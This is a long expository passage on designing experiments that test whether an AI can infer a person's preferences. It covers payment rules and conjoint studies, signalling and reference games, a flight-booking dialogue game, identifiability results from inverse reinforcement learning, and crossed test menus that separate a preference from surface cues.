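Giving participants a short description of the procedure without the winning chances was a compromise that worked fairly well, with 24.5% of reports false. So an experimenter can truthfully say that honest answers pay best and describe the procedure in words. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this because incentives are supposed to work through people understanding them. A simpler rule, such as a bonus for a correct guess, avoids much of the difficulty, but it reveals only what people think is most likely, not how sure they are.

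### Hypothetical and real choices

Payment rules can backfire, so an experimenter might instead pay a flat fee and ask people what they would choose. Market researchers have compared hypothetical and real choices many times in conjoint analysis, which shows people a series of menus and estimates how much each product feature matters to them. These estimates are preference weights, like the traveller's θ.

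*Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis* (2005), by Min Ding and colleagues, describes an experiment in a Chinese restaurant. Some diners made hypothetical choices between dinner specials, while others made choices that had real consequences. The researchers then used the weights estimated from each diner's choices to predict which dinner that person would take from a new menu of 20, or whether they would take none. *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (2024), by Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, reports that the predictions were right 26% of the time after hypothetical choices and 48% of the time after real ones. Guessing would have been right about 5% of the time. A second experiment, with 30 snacks, showed a smaller improvement, from 13% to 18%.

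Each group in these experiments had only about 30 people, but later work supports their results. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues collected 18 comparisons, and real consequences improved the predictions in 17. In a smartwatch study with about 263 people per group, a 1-in-500 chance of a real reward raised accuracy from 24% to 33%. This is compatible with Calford and Chakraborty's results, because a small chance of payment can be better than none and still worse than certain payment.

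Giving choices real consequences can be expensive if every option has to exist, since an experimenter can hardly buy any flight that a traveller might design. *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis* (Ding, 2007) describes a method that needs only one real product, in that case an iPod package. The researcher uses a person's choices to estimate what she would pay for the product, then applies the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism to that estimate. If her answers misrepresent her tastes, she may pay more than she wants to or miss a bargain. An AI could make the estimate from a conversation instead, with one real flight as the prize. A drawback is that participants have to trust an estimate they can't check.

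Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues also tested what happens when later questions depend on earlier answers. In their adaptive version, people designed an ideal product, judged variations on it, and then chose between the acceptable ones in a knockout tournament. In an online experiment with food processors, the researchers predicted choices from a new menu of ten:

| | Hypothetical choices | Real consequences |
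|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | 19% correct | 26% correct |
| Adaptive questions | 38% correct | 41% correct |

Here, adaptive questions improved the predictions more than payment did. In the paid adaptive version, participants could win the product that won their tournament. This design gives them little reason to misreport, and less than other adaptive designs do, because truthful choices advance their favourite to the final.

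### When answers shape later offers

An AI that learns during an interaction will normally change its offers as it learns, and our traveller can take advantage of this. Say she still values a direct flight at $60 more than a flight with one stop. The AI offers her the direct flight for $50 extra. If she accepts, it tries $70 in the next round, and if she refuses, it tries $30. This is a sensible way to search for her price. The experimenter uses random problem selection, so each round has a 50% chance of counting.

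| | Round 1: $50 extra | Round 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is truthful | Accepts and gains $10 | $70 extra: refuses and gains $0 | $5 |
| She misreports | Refuses and gains $0 | $30 extra: accepts and gains $30 | $15 |

Refusing the first offer triples her average gain. The AI infers that a direct flight is worth $30 to $50 to her, but truthful answers would have shown that it is worth $50 to $70. Random problem selection fails here because her first choice affects what she can get in the second round.

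Healy's remedy adapts the questions but not the payment. Before the interaction, the experimenter secretly draws one of the three prices. Afterwards, the traveller gets whatever her answers imply at that price. If she truthfully accepted at $50 and refused at $70, the experimenter can infer that she would also accept at $30. She gains $30, $10 or nothing, depending on the price drawn, for an average of $13.33. If she untruthfully refused at $50 and then accepted at $30, she gains only when the price drawn is $30, for an average of $10. The AI still needs to ask only two questions. Healy knows of only one experiment that has used this method.

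The method works for prices because one answer logically implies others. Conversations are harder because nobody can list in advance everything an AI might ask. An experimenter can instead fix a set of held-out menus beforehand, let the AI choose from them on the traveller's behalf, and give her one of the flights it chose. Her answers cannot improve the menus, so she benefits from helping the AI understand her. But this is not strictly incentive compatible, because her best answer depends on how the AI will use it. If she suspects the AI gives too much weight to saving money, she may exaggerate and say she would pay anything to fly direct.

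Experimenters can also hide from participants how the offers adapt. Calford and Chakraborty showed their questions one at a time so that participants couldn't plan ahead. Concealment is less reliable over many rounds, since participants may notice that refusing brings better offers.

Even a traveller who doesn't want a better price may misreport her preferences, for example by asking for an odd flight early on to learn how the AI reacts, because knowing this will help her later. Healy suggests giving participants the same information whatever they choose, which here would mean showing her how the AI responds to various requests before she starts.

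### A working design

Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment uses many of these ideas. It compared an agent that saw people's choices from 13 pairs of lotteries with one that read their instructions. Participants wrote the instructions with their earlier choices in view and had to spend at least a minute on them. Each participant and both agents then chose from 13 new pairs, and the agent the participant had picked to act for her supplied a fourth set of choices.

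To determine each participant's bonus, the experimenters drew one of the four sets at random, then drew one decision from that set and played out its lottery. Each set gave participants a reason to take a different part of the experiment seriously.

| Who made the decisions in the set | What the participant gained by doing well |
|---|---|
| The agent that saw her earlier choices | Choosing truthfully from the first 13 pairs |
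| The agent that read her instructions | Writing clear and informative instructions |
| Whichever agent she had picked | Picking the agent that would choose better for her |
| The participant herself | Choosing truthfully from the new pairs |

Only one decision counts toward each participant's payment, so participants can't combine bets across decisions. Nothing they do in the first part changes the new pairs, so they can't earn better offers by misreporting. They also didn't know that their choices from the new pairs would be used to grade the agents. Otherwise they might have tried to be consistent with their instructions instead of choosing what they wanted.

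Everyone received $5 for finishing, and total pay averaged $12 for 27 minutes. Ellis and Huang excluded the six people with uninformative instructions and another 23 who had pasted text into theirs.

There were three kinds of pairs. In easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better or worth much more on average. In hard pairs, the lotteries were closer in value and had more possible outcomes. The third kind tested for a well-known inconsistency, in which people prefer a sure amount to a good chance of a larger one, but switch when both chances shrink by the same proportion. The table shows how often each method predicted a participant's choices in the new pairs.

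| Basis for the prediction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Pairs testing for inconsistency | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices | 99% | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| Written instructions | 95% | 66% | 66% | 71% |
| No information about the person | – | – | – | 65% |
| Economic model fitted to earlier choices | – | – | – | 75% |

An agent that saw only two of a person's choices did about as well as the one that read the instructions, provided both choices came from the hard or inconsistency-testing pairs. With two easy choices, it reached only 68%. The averages also don't show how much people differed. Earlier choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants, and instructions did for 28%.

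Participants had a financial reason to pick the better agent, but they had poor insight into how accurate the agents were. They guessed how many choices each agent would predict correctly and earned 25 cents for each correct guess, a simple rule that leaves little room for the hedging Danz and colleagues observed. Most people (82%) had picked an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other. But those who picked the agent with their instructions thought it was the more accurate one, when on average it was less accurate. Those who picked the agent with their choices were right on average about which was better, but greatly overestimated its lead.

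The design has two weak points. The first 13 choices affected a participant's pay only through what an agent learned from them, so a participant who doubted the agent's judgement could have exaggerated her tastes. Each of her own choices from the new pairs had only a 1-in-52 chance of determining her bonus, and at similar odds, Calford and Chakraborty's participants were noticeably less careful. Some of the choices that Ellis and Huang used as the answer key may therefore have been careless, and no agent could be expected to predict those.

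Participants who were more often inconsistent in the first 13 pairs were harder to predict, especially from their instructions, and carelessness may also explain part of this. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. But Calford and Chakraborty found that random payment makes people look more inconsistent on questions of this kind. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by repeating, at the end, one of the pairs that test for inconsistency, telling a random half of the participants that it alone decides their bonus, and seeing whether they are still inconsistent.

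## Reference and signalling games as tests of preference inference

Paying our traveller can give her a reason to help the AI, but the rules of the game determine what kind of help is worth giving. If the AI only has to book the flight she has in mind, she can name the flight without explaining why she wants it. Economists study such exchanges with signalling games, and linguists study them with reference games. Either kind of game can test preference inference, but only if it is modified.

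### When interests diverge

In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message and another player acts on it. Both players' earnings depend on the information and the action. Here the traveller is the sender, her preference is the private information, the AI is the receiver and the booking is the action.

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in his book *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals can acquire a meaning without anyone first agreeing on it in words. The players in his games want the same outcome. In one of his examples, a lookout hangs one lantern in a church tower if the British are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The opposite code would work just as well if the lookout and the rider, Paul Revere, both used it.

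Messages carry less information when the players want different things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed this for cheap talk, in which messages don't directly affect payoffs and the receiver can't check them. Suppose our traveller's employer pays for her flights, and a booking agent acting for the employer decides how much to spend on comfort. The right amount for the employer depends on how tiring the trip is, and only the traveller knows it. It is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The traveller always wants $10 more. Each player's loss is the squared difference between what the agent spends and what that player wants.

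If the agent believed any figure she named, she would add $10 to the right amount. The agent would learn to subtract $10, so she would add $20, and soon the agent could learn nothing from exact figures. It can still learn from a vaguer message. Suppose she reports "low" when the right amount is below $30 and "high" when it is above. The agent then spends the middle of the reported range, which is $15 for "low" and $65 for "high". When the right amount is exactly $30, she wants $40, which is $25 away from either, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. Below $30 she prefers $15 and above it she prefers $65, so she has no reason to lie.

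| How much more she wants than the employer | Ranges that she can truthfully tell apart |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Every amount |
| $5 | $0–13, $13–47 and $47–100 |
| $10 | $0–30 and $30–100 |
| $25 or more | None: the agent learns nothing |

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in any equilibrium in effect reveals only the range that contains the truth. In the best equilibrium, the messages become more informative as the players' interests move closer together.

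An experimenter can accidentally give the players conflicting interests, for instance by paying a human assistant a commission on expensive flights. The traveller would then hide how much she is willing to spend. An AI in the assistant's place would get a low score however good it was at inference, because her messages wouldn't contain the information it needed. The simplest way to prevent this is to pay both players for the same result.

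### Reference games and the rational speech act model

In a reference game, a speaker describes one item in a visible set so that a listener can pick it out. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) treats this as a signalling game in which words have their ordinary meanings. Both players score 1 if the listener picks the right item and 0 otherwise, so neither has a motive to hide anything.

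Linguists use these games to study how listeners infer more from a word than its literal meaning. Suppose our traveller has one of these flights in mind and may use only one word to identify it.

| Flight | Carrier | Stops |
|---|---|---|
| D | JetBlue | none |
| E | JetBlue | one |
| F | Delta | none |

She says "JetBlue", which is true of both D and E. She is more likely to mean D, because if she had meant E, she could have said "one-stop", which fits no other flight.

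Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, put this reasoning into a formula now known as the rational speech act model. It has three steps, written here for a word w and an item x:

L₀(x | w) = 1/n(w) if w is true of x, and 0 otherwise

S(w | x) ∝ L₀(x | w)^λ

L(x | w) ∝ S(w | x) × P(x)

L₀ is an imaginary listener who takes words literally and guesses among the n(w) items that the word fits. S is a speaker who favours words that would lead this literal listener to the right item, and λ sets how strongly, much as β does in the choice rule. L is a listener who reasons about that speaker using Bayes' rule. P(x) is the chance that the speaker means x before anyone has spoken, and it is higher for items that stand out. With λ = 1 and all three flights equally likely at the start, the model gives these results:

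| Flight she means | Words she might use | Belief after "JetBlue" |
|---|---|---|
| D | "JetBlue" 1/2, "direct" 1/2 | 60% |
| E | "JetBlue" 1/3, "one-stop" 2/3 | 40% |
| F | "Delta" 2/3, "direct" 1/3 | 0% |

Frank and Goodman tested the model with simple coloured shapes and 745 online participants. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for an object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which measured P(x). A third group saw a real word, such as "blue", and bet on the object. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. How much an object stood out did not by itself predict listeners' bets.

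But a model can fit people's average choices and still describe few of the individuals. Franke and Degen gave listeners puzzles with the same structure as the flights above, using monsters and robots in hats. The 51 people they analysed chose the item the model favours 57% of the time, close to the 60% in the table, but some drew the inference much more often than others. A model with several types of listener, including some who take words literally, fitted the choices better than one in which everybody reasons alike. Speakers were more uniform, and most of them chose informative words. Because listeners vary this much, an experimenter who hires people as assistants to compare with an AI will get a human score that depends a good deal on who takes part.

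### Finding the item is not enough

None of these formulas contains θ. The hidden variable in a reference game is the item the speaker means, and the score doesn't depend on why the speaker wanted it. An AI that finds flight B on Menu 1 by matching the word "JetBlue" to the list gets a perfect score.

Players can even win without grasping what the items are. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated a well-known experiment in which two small neural networks learn to play a reference game with photographs. The sender sees two pictures, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and picks one of 100 meaningless symbols. The receiver uses the symbol to try to pick the right picture. Both networks are rewarded when it succeeds, and over many games they develop a shared code. In a harder version, the receiver sees a different beaver and a different bayonet. This was meant to make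 the networks use symbols for kinds of things, since they could no longer refer to details of a particular photograph.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training | Same new photographs for both | Different new photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs for both | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

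Noise contains no recognisable objects, so the networks must have been comparing low-level properties of the two inputs. When the experimenters swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in over 99% of cases, as expected if the symbols meant something like "the one with more of this". The networks' measures of similarity between pictures also became closely aligned with each other, but moved away from human judgements of similarity. For example, they placed two photographs of avocados far apart, and a picture of a cabin in a field close to one of a telephone.

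These networks were trained only on the game, so the result doesn't directly apply to language models, whose training also covers subjects such as animals and airlines. It does undermine two common arguments about scores. The networks won on photographs they had never seen, so success on new items did not prove that they had learned the concepts. The harder version did not force them to learn the concepts, although its designers had good reason to expect that it would. A similar check for a booking game would replace the flights with meaningless codes. If the traveller can still say "the one starting with Q" and the AI still scores well, the game can be won by identifying the item without inferring the traveller's preferences.

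### The flight-booking game

Lin and colleagues designed a game that keeps the conversation of a reference game but gives the speaker a lasting preference and the listener a reason to learn it. They recruited online workers in pairs. One worker, the user, saw eight preference weights for features such as carrier, price and number of stops. Each weight was drawn at random from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which allows 390,625 possible preferences. The other worker, the assistant, never saw the weights.

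A game had six rounds, and the weights stayed the same throughout:

1. In the first round, both players see three flights. The user describes the best one under the weights.
2. In each later round, they see three new flights. The assistant either books one at once or asks the user for another description.
3. If the assistant books the best flight, both players earn points, with more points for each round in which the assistant didn't need help.
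4. If the assistant books the wrong flight, both players lose points, and the user has to describe the right one.

The points give both players the same interests, which avoids the problem that Crawford and Sobel describe. They also make some truthful messages more valuable than others. If a user says "the JetBlue one" in round one, the assistant has enough information for that round but will have to ask again in round two. If the user instead says "I want as few stops as possible and don't care about the carrier", they may earn points for several rounds without typing anything else.

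In Lin and colleagues' study, workers played 813 games and wrote 2,568 messages. Some messages identified a particular flight, and some expressed a more general preference. "One stop that is short" picks out a flight and also hints at a taste for short trips. Another message begins "if i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american".

An assistant that asks for help can still do well in this game by finding one described flight after another. Lin and colleagues therefore based their main measure on held-out menus, which come with no messages, so the model must rely on what it has learned about the user. After each message in the conversation, they applied the model's best estimate of the weights to 1,000 randomly generated menus of three flights. The estimate was right on a menu if it picked the same flight as the true weights.

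### Two reasons for choosing a word

To learn from messages, Lin and colleagues needed a model of how people with different weights talk. They assumed that a message can serve to get the right flight booked now or to tell the assistant about the user's tastes:

P(w | θ, menu) = α P_action(w | θ, menu) + (1 − α) P_reward(w | θ)

P_action is the chance of message w from a user who only wants to identify the best flight on the current menu. It is the sum, over all flights on the menu, of the chance that the user wants a flight times the chance that she would describe it with w. P_reward is the chance of w from a user who is describing her tastes and ignoring the menu. Lin and colleagues call α the user's "nearsightedness". It ranges from 0, when she thinks only about future bookings, to 1, when she thinks only about the present one.

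In Menu 1, there are again three equally likely reasons for choosing B. The traveller likes direct flights, JetBlue or expensive flights. For simplicity, we assume that all three kinds of traveller are certain to want B. The words "JetBlue", "direct" and "priciest" each identify B. A traveller who only wants to identify B uses each word a third of the time, whatever her reason for wanting it. A traveller who is describing her tastes says "JetBlue" with probability 0.8 if she likes JetBlue, and with probability 0.1 if she likes direct flights or expensive flights instead.

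She says "JetBlue". At α = 0.5, a JetBlue lover would say this with probability 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.57, and each of the others would with probability 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ 0.22. Bayes' rule then gives the belief in the last column.

| α | Chance that a JetBlue lover says "JetBlue" | Chance for each of the others | Belief that she likes JetBlue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
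| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

So the same word from the same menu can be strong evidence of her tastes or no evidence of them. The two flights from the first section, a JetBlue flight with one stop and a direct Delta flight, both cost $250. At α = 1, this AI has no reason to choose one over the other. At any lower α, it books the JetBlue flight. That is right if she was describing her tastes and wrong if "JetBlue" was just the first label that came to mind, and the AI can't tell which from one message.

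Further rounds can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose she looks at these two flights and asks for the direct one. A JetBlue lover would never do that, and someone who only likes expensive flights would do it half the time, since the prices are equal. Counting only the flight she asked for, an AI that had given the JetBlue explanation a probability of 0.57 now rules it out and assigns a probability of two thirds to a preference for direct flights and one third to a preference for expensive ones.

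### How well the model recovered the weights

Lin and colleagues compared three versions of their model. They also calculated how well an assistant would do if it knew some of the eight weights perfectly and nothing about the rest.

| What the assistant goes by | Correct on held-out menus |
|---|---|
| Only the flights that users asked for (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| Only the words, as descriptions of taste (α = 0) | 57.8% |
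| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Perfect knowledge of one weight | 43.0% |
| Perfect knowledge of two weights | 51.5% |
| Perfect knowledge of three weights | 60.2% |
| Perfect knowledge of four weights | 64.7% |

Guessing would give 33%, so the model learned a fair amount about what users wanted. Using both sources was better than using either alone, and the differences are statistically significant, though the gain over words alone is just 1.3 points. The best version did about as well as an assistant that knew three of the eight weights.

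Messages helped most in the early rounds. People tend to mention what matters most to them, and a single message can establish a large weight. But they keep mentioning the same things, so a fifth message may add little to the first. Each new flight they ask for, by contrast, is evidence about all eight weights, including those nobody would bother to mention.

The 52.8% probably understates what can be learned from choices. Users in this game never click on a flight, so the model has to infer the chosen flight from the message, and the component that did this was right only 74% of the time. When Lin and colleagues excluded the messages it had matched to the wrong flight, the combined model's lead over words alone after six messages grew from two points to six. Some of what looks like poor preference inference was therefore a failure at the older task of identifying which item a message refers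 to.

A fixed α is another weakness, because people switch between naming flights and describing tastes. Lin and colleagues calculated that the score would rise to 62.9% if the model always used whichever of the two single-source versions was more accurate in that round. Nobody could do this in practice, since it requires knowing the right answers, but the result suggests roughly how much an AI could gain by judging from the message itself why the user chose those words.

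The 59.1% figure is hard to interpret as a measure of how well an AI would serve ordinary people. The messages came from the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best, and typical messages would presumably be harder to learn from. Human assistants faced only the next menu in the sequence, not the 1,000 held-out menus, so it is unclear whether a person would have done better. The model is also old, and later versions of the task use large language models.

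### Learning from how a listener chooses

In the flight game, the assistant learns about the speaker, but a speaker can also learn about the listener by leaving a choice open and seeing what the listener picks. If the AI offers our traveller "a JetBlue flight" when the options are D, E and F above, she can take D or E. Taking D suggests that she likes to fly direct. If the AI had offered "the direct JetBlue flight", it would have learned nothing from her acceptance about how she feels about stops.

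*Active Iterative Social Inference in Multi-Trial Signaling Games* (Achimova, Scontras and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people can infer a listener's preferences from the objects the listener picks after hearing an ambiguous word. Participants saw three objects that differed in shape, colour and texture, and a word, such as "red", that could describe more than one of them. A simulated listener then picked an object according to a fixed order of preference, such as clouds over circles over squares. After each of four rounds with the same listener, participants used sliders to rate how much that listener liked each shape.

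In the first experiment, 55 people saw words that the experimenters had chosen. When the listener had directly chosen her favourite over both alternatives, participants had identified it by the last round 86% of the time. When they had to combine two rounds (she chose clouds over circles, then circles over squares), they did so only 50% of the time. Some seem to have given too much weight to the latest round and ranked circles first. The instruction that the listener always picks her "favorite" may have encouraged this mistake, because a participant who had just watched her pick a circle could take it literally.

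In the second experiment, participants chose the words themselves, and their success rate on the harder orders was 72%. Those who chose more revealing words also learned more, and differences in word quality accounted for 46% of the variation in learning. Achimova and colleagues take this as evidence that an active role helps. It may help, but the 72% comes disproportionately from people who understood the task, because participants only got enough information to work out the whole order if they picked suitable words. That understanding could also explain why people who chose better words learned more.

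For a test of AI, the larger limitation is that participants knew which kind of feature to look at. Someone rating shapes never had to ask whether the listener had picked the red cloud for its shape or its stripes, which is the question flight B raises. Achimova and colleagues call what participants inferred "choice priors", meaning whatever makes a listener more likely to choose an object, because the task can't separate a liking from other causes. The simulated listeners were also perfectly consistent, unlike real travellers.

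People seem to accumulate evidence over rounds roughly as Bayes' rule describes. Achimova, Eisemann and Butz (2020), in *Bayesian inference in dialogue*, found that a model that carried its beliefs from one round to the next predicted participants' judgements better than one that started afresh each round. A human assistant is therefore a reasonable, though error-prone, comparison for an AI in a game with several rounds.

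### Words and choices outside the laboratory

Lin and colleagues found that words revealed more about users' preferences than choices did, but the users were describing weights they had been assigned. When people have their own preferences, choices can reveal more than words, as they did when Ellis and Huang's agents predicted choices between lotteries. Recommendation systems allow a third comparison because they can use both what people wrote and what they clicked, watched or bought.

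In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared predictions from written profiles of people's tastes with predictions from records of the items each person had interacted with. Such records are usually used for collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories liked. Predictions from text were substantially better when a person had little history, and they stayed competitive as the history grew. Combining the two sources worked best. This resembles the result in the flight game, where words were most useful early on and choices added information that words left out.

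Cruz and colleagues also had a language model turn each profile into a short table of features, and the tables kept most of the text's predictive value. This suggests that what people write about their tastes can often be reduced to a list of features, which is encouraging for the simple model of the person that most experiments use. They say text might do so well because people form preferences over the features of items rather than the items themselves.

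Whether the sentence is independent evidence depends on who wrote it. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most systems that use written profiles take keywords from people's reviews or have a language model write the profile from their history. If a language model writes "prefers JetBlue" because our traveller booked flight B, the profile contains a guess about her reasons that the booking doesn't support. Any system that uses the profile will also use the guess, which will look like something she said.

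A fairer comparison gets both descriptions of tastes and example choices directly from the person. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) asked people to write short paragraphs about the films they liked and disliked, and then to name five of each. An experimenter could do the same with flights by asking each traveller for a description of her tastes and a few bookings, then testing predictions from each kind of evidence on the same held-out menus.

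Another way to make a written profile a person's own is to let her correct it. *From Weights to Words* infers statements from people's choices and lets them correct those statements. This gives each person a first guess, so she only has to notice which parts are wrong.

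## Test items that separate a preference from a surface cue

Many preferences fit the same choices, so the AI can fail to infer a traveller's preference even when she is paid well and wants to help. She could pick flight B from Menu 1 a thousand times without revealing whether she likes direct flights, JetBlue or high prices. Economists call this an identification problem. Experimenters can solve much of it by offering her other menus, but no set of menus would solve all of it.

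### How many preferences fit one choice

In machine learning, inferring an agent's goals from its behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers represent the goals as a reward function, which gives the value of each situation to the agent. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given behavior optimal. The main difficulty was that many different reward functions do this for the same behavior. A function that values every situation at zero always does, because every behavior then earns the same reward.

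Ng and Russell's agent acts over many steps and never makes a mistake. For a single choice from a menu, the same reasoning gives simple inequalities. If our traveller always takes the flight she values most, her choice of x over y means that θ·(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ 0. Taking B over A, and B over C, therefore tells us that

θ₁ + 1.5θ₂ − 2θ₃ ≥ 0

θ₁ + 0.5θ₂ − θ₃ ≥ 0

Here θ₁ is her weight for JetBlue, θ₂ for each $100 of the price and θ₃ for each stop. Both inequalities hold if her only preference is for direct flights, for JetBlue or for expensive flights. They also hold if she has no preference, θ = (0, 0, 0), and for infinitely many combinations, such as disliking stops a lot and high prices a little.

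A few more choices make it implausible that the traveller has no preference. A traveller choosing at random would pick the direct flight from ten three-flight menus in a row only about once in 59,000 attempts. To separate the other explanations, the experimenter needs a menu on which they would lead the traveller to choose different flights.

### Menu 2

Menu 2 offers three new flights. The last three columns give the chance that she picks each one, again with β = 1.

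| Flight | Carrier | Price | Stops | If she likes direct flights | If she likes JetBlue | If she likes expensive flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | JetBlue | $250 | one | 24% | 58% | 14% |
| E | Delta | $300 | none (direct) | 67% | 21% | 23% |
| F | United | $400 | two | 9% | 21% | 63% |

She picks E. An AI that has seen only her two choices now gives the direct-flight explanation a probability of 64%, up from 37%. The AI that took "the JetBlue one" as a sign of loyalty now favors direct flights too. Its probability for direct flights rises from 28% to 54%, and its probability for JetBlue falls from 49% to 30%.

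Menu 2 is a conflict item, a test menu on which the preference and a surface cue point to different options. If the experimenter leaves it out of the evidence and then asks the AI to book from it, booking D suggests that the AI has learned to pick JetBlue, and booking F suggests that it has learned to pick expensive flights. The menu can't also be used as evidence, because an AI that has seen her take E could simply repeat that choice from memory.

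We still learn little from her two choices about how much she dislikes stops. Suppose she doesn't care about the carrier and would rather pay less. By taking B over A, she paid $150 to avoid two stops, so avoiding a stop is worth at least $75 to her. On Menu 2 she paid only $50 to avoid one, which doesn't raise that minimum. An AI could know that she likes direct flights but not whether to book one that costs $100 more.

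### What more menus can settle

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) studied an experimenter who can choose the situations in which an agent acts. Some ambiguity about the agent's rewards is only a matter of units, since the agent behaves the same whether we count them in dollars or cents. They showed that the experimenter can remove the rest with few experiments. Their method first finds the agent's best and worst outcomes. It then has the agent choose between each remaining outcome and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. Each choice halves the remaining range of odds, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes and of the precision required.

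Halving works for prices too. If a direct flight is worth somewhere between $0 and $400 extra to our traveller, eight well-chosen menus narrow this to a range of less than $2. (The experimenter needs a payment rule that doesn't reward her for refusing early offers.)

Amin and Singh also simulated an agent in mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10 points, five worth 1 and the others nothing. When they observed the agent in only one maze, even the best of 1,300 methods misjudged some square by more than 5 points. An agent that walks through a square may value it or may just be passing through to a better one, and moving the walls can show which.

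These results assume an agent that never makes errors. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2021) gives fairly weak conditions under which estimates converge on one true preference as choices accumulate, even when people make errors.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) found that perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of a person's preferences, while noisy ones, in which the person sometimes errs, can also reveal their strength. Suppose our traveller takes the direct flight 88% of the time when it costs $40 extra and 73% of the time when it costs $60 extra. Under the choice rule, her log-odds of taking it fall from 2 to 1, so they should reach zero at $80. That is how much extra a direct flight is worth to her. If she had taken it every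 time at both prices, we would know only that it was worth more than $60 extra. This estimate depends on the exact form of the noise and on many repeated choices, as Skalse and colleagues point out.

### What no menu can settle

An experimenter can extend a result only to conditions that the menus cover. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function inferred in one environment can be almost unconstrained in another, if rewards depend on how an action turns out. Suppose our traveller misses a tight connection half the time, and her choices show that booking it is worth −1 to her on average. Making the connection might be worth 0 and missing it −2, or they might be worth 1 and −3. If the airline changes its schedule so that she misses only one connection in ten, the booking is worth −0.2 under the first pair of values and 0.6 under the second. An AI choosing between this flight and staying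 at home, which is worth 0, can't tell which she would want unless the menus varied the odds of missing the connection.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that any model of how wants turn into choices will be wrong to some degree, and work out how wrong the standard ones can be before they mislead. They discuss a finding by Freedman and colleagues that being mistaken about which options a person had can ruin the inference. If a website hides flight E behind a "show more" button and our traveller takes D, an AI that assumes she saw E will conclude that she doesn't mind a stop. An experimenter can easily avoid this error by showing her and the AI the same options.

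In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an AI that already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They split the person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns wants into actions, and prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a strange enough planner. Our traveller might take direct flights because she likes them, because she hates them and always takes what she likes least, or because she wants nothing and acts out of blind habit. All three explanations predict the same choice on every possible menu, so no conflict item can separate them.

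Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't identify a person's true preferences, given any reasonable measure of simplicity. For example, "she likes direct flights and takes what she likes" is about as simple as "she dislikes direct flights and takes what she dislikes", because the two differ by only two minus signs. They also conjecture that absurd explanations will often be simpler than the true one, because a realistic account of human biases needs so much detail.

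They conclude that the AI needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, and that observation alone cannot supply them. This matters little if the experimenter claims only that an AI can predict our traveller's choices, because the strange explanations make the same predictions. With an assigned preference, the experimenter has to assume only that she would rather earn more money. The problem is serious when the experimenter measures her preferences and claims that she will be glad of what the AI books. For example, the owner of the smart pantry eats every bag of Doritos whether she loves them or can't resist them, so watching her eat doesn't show which is true.

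### Crossing the features

Menu 2 has loopholes of its own. Flight E is second on the list, as B was on Menu 1, so an AI that always books the second flight gets both right. E also has the middle price. Adding one menu for each new suspicion would take a long time, and it is better to plan a set of menus in which no other feature goes along with the preferred one. Three menus are enough for a small example:

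| | JetBlue | Delta | United |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu 3 | $250, direct | $300, two stops | $400, one stop |
| Menu 4 | $300, one stop | $400, direct | $250, two stops |
| Menu 5 | $400, two stops | $250, one stop | $300, direct |

Statisticians call these features crossed, because each carrier, price and number of stops appears once with every value of the other two features. A traveller who wants to fly direct books JetBlue on the first menu, Delta on the second and United on the third. An AI that always books JetBlue is right on one menu out of three, which is no better than guessing. The same is true of an AI that always books the cheapest flight, the most expensive one or the one in between.

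Crossed menus make JetBlue the right answer some of the time, so that avoiding JetBlue doesn't become a new surface cue. If JetBlue were wrong on every menu, an AI that booked it would score zero, but an AI that had learned only to avoid it would guess between the other two flights and be right half the time.

The order of the options also needs balancing. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models revise their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires, repeats each multiple-choice question once for every option, rotating the options by one place each time. Suppose being in place ℓ adds δ_ℓ to an option's probability. The probabilities must add up to 1 in every arrangement, so the δs add up to 0. Over the full cycle each option gets every δ once, so its average probability is what it would have been without any bias. With five options this takes 5 questions,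 while trying every order would take 120. The bias cancels exactly only if a place has the same effect on every option. If a model favours the first place mainly when it is unsure, some bias will remain.

### The average person's taste

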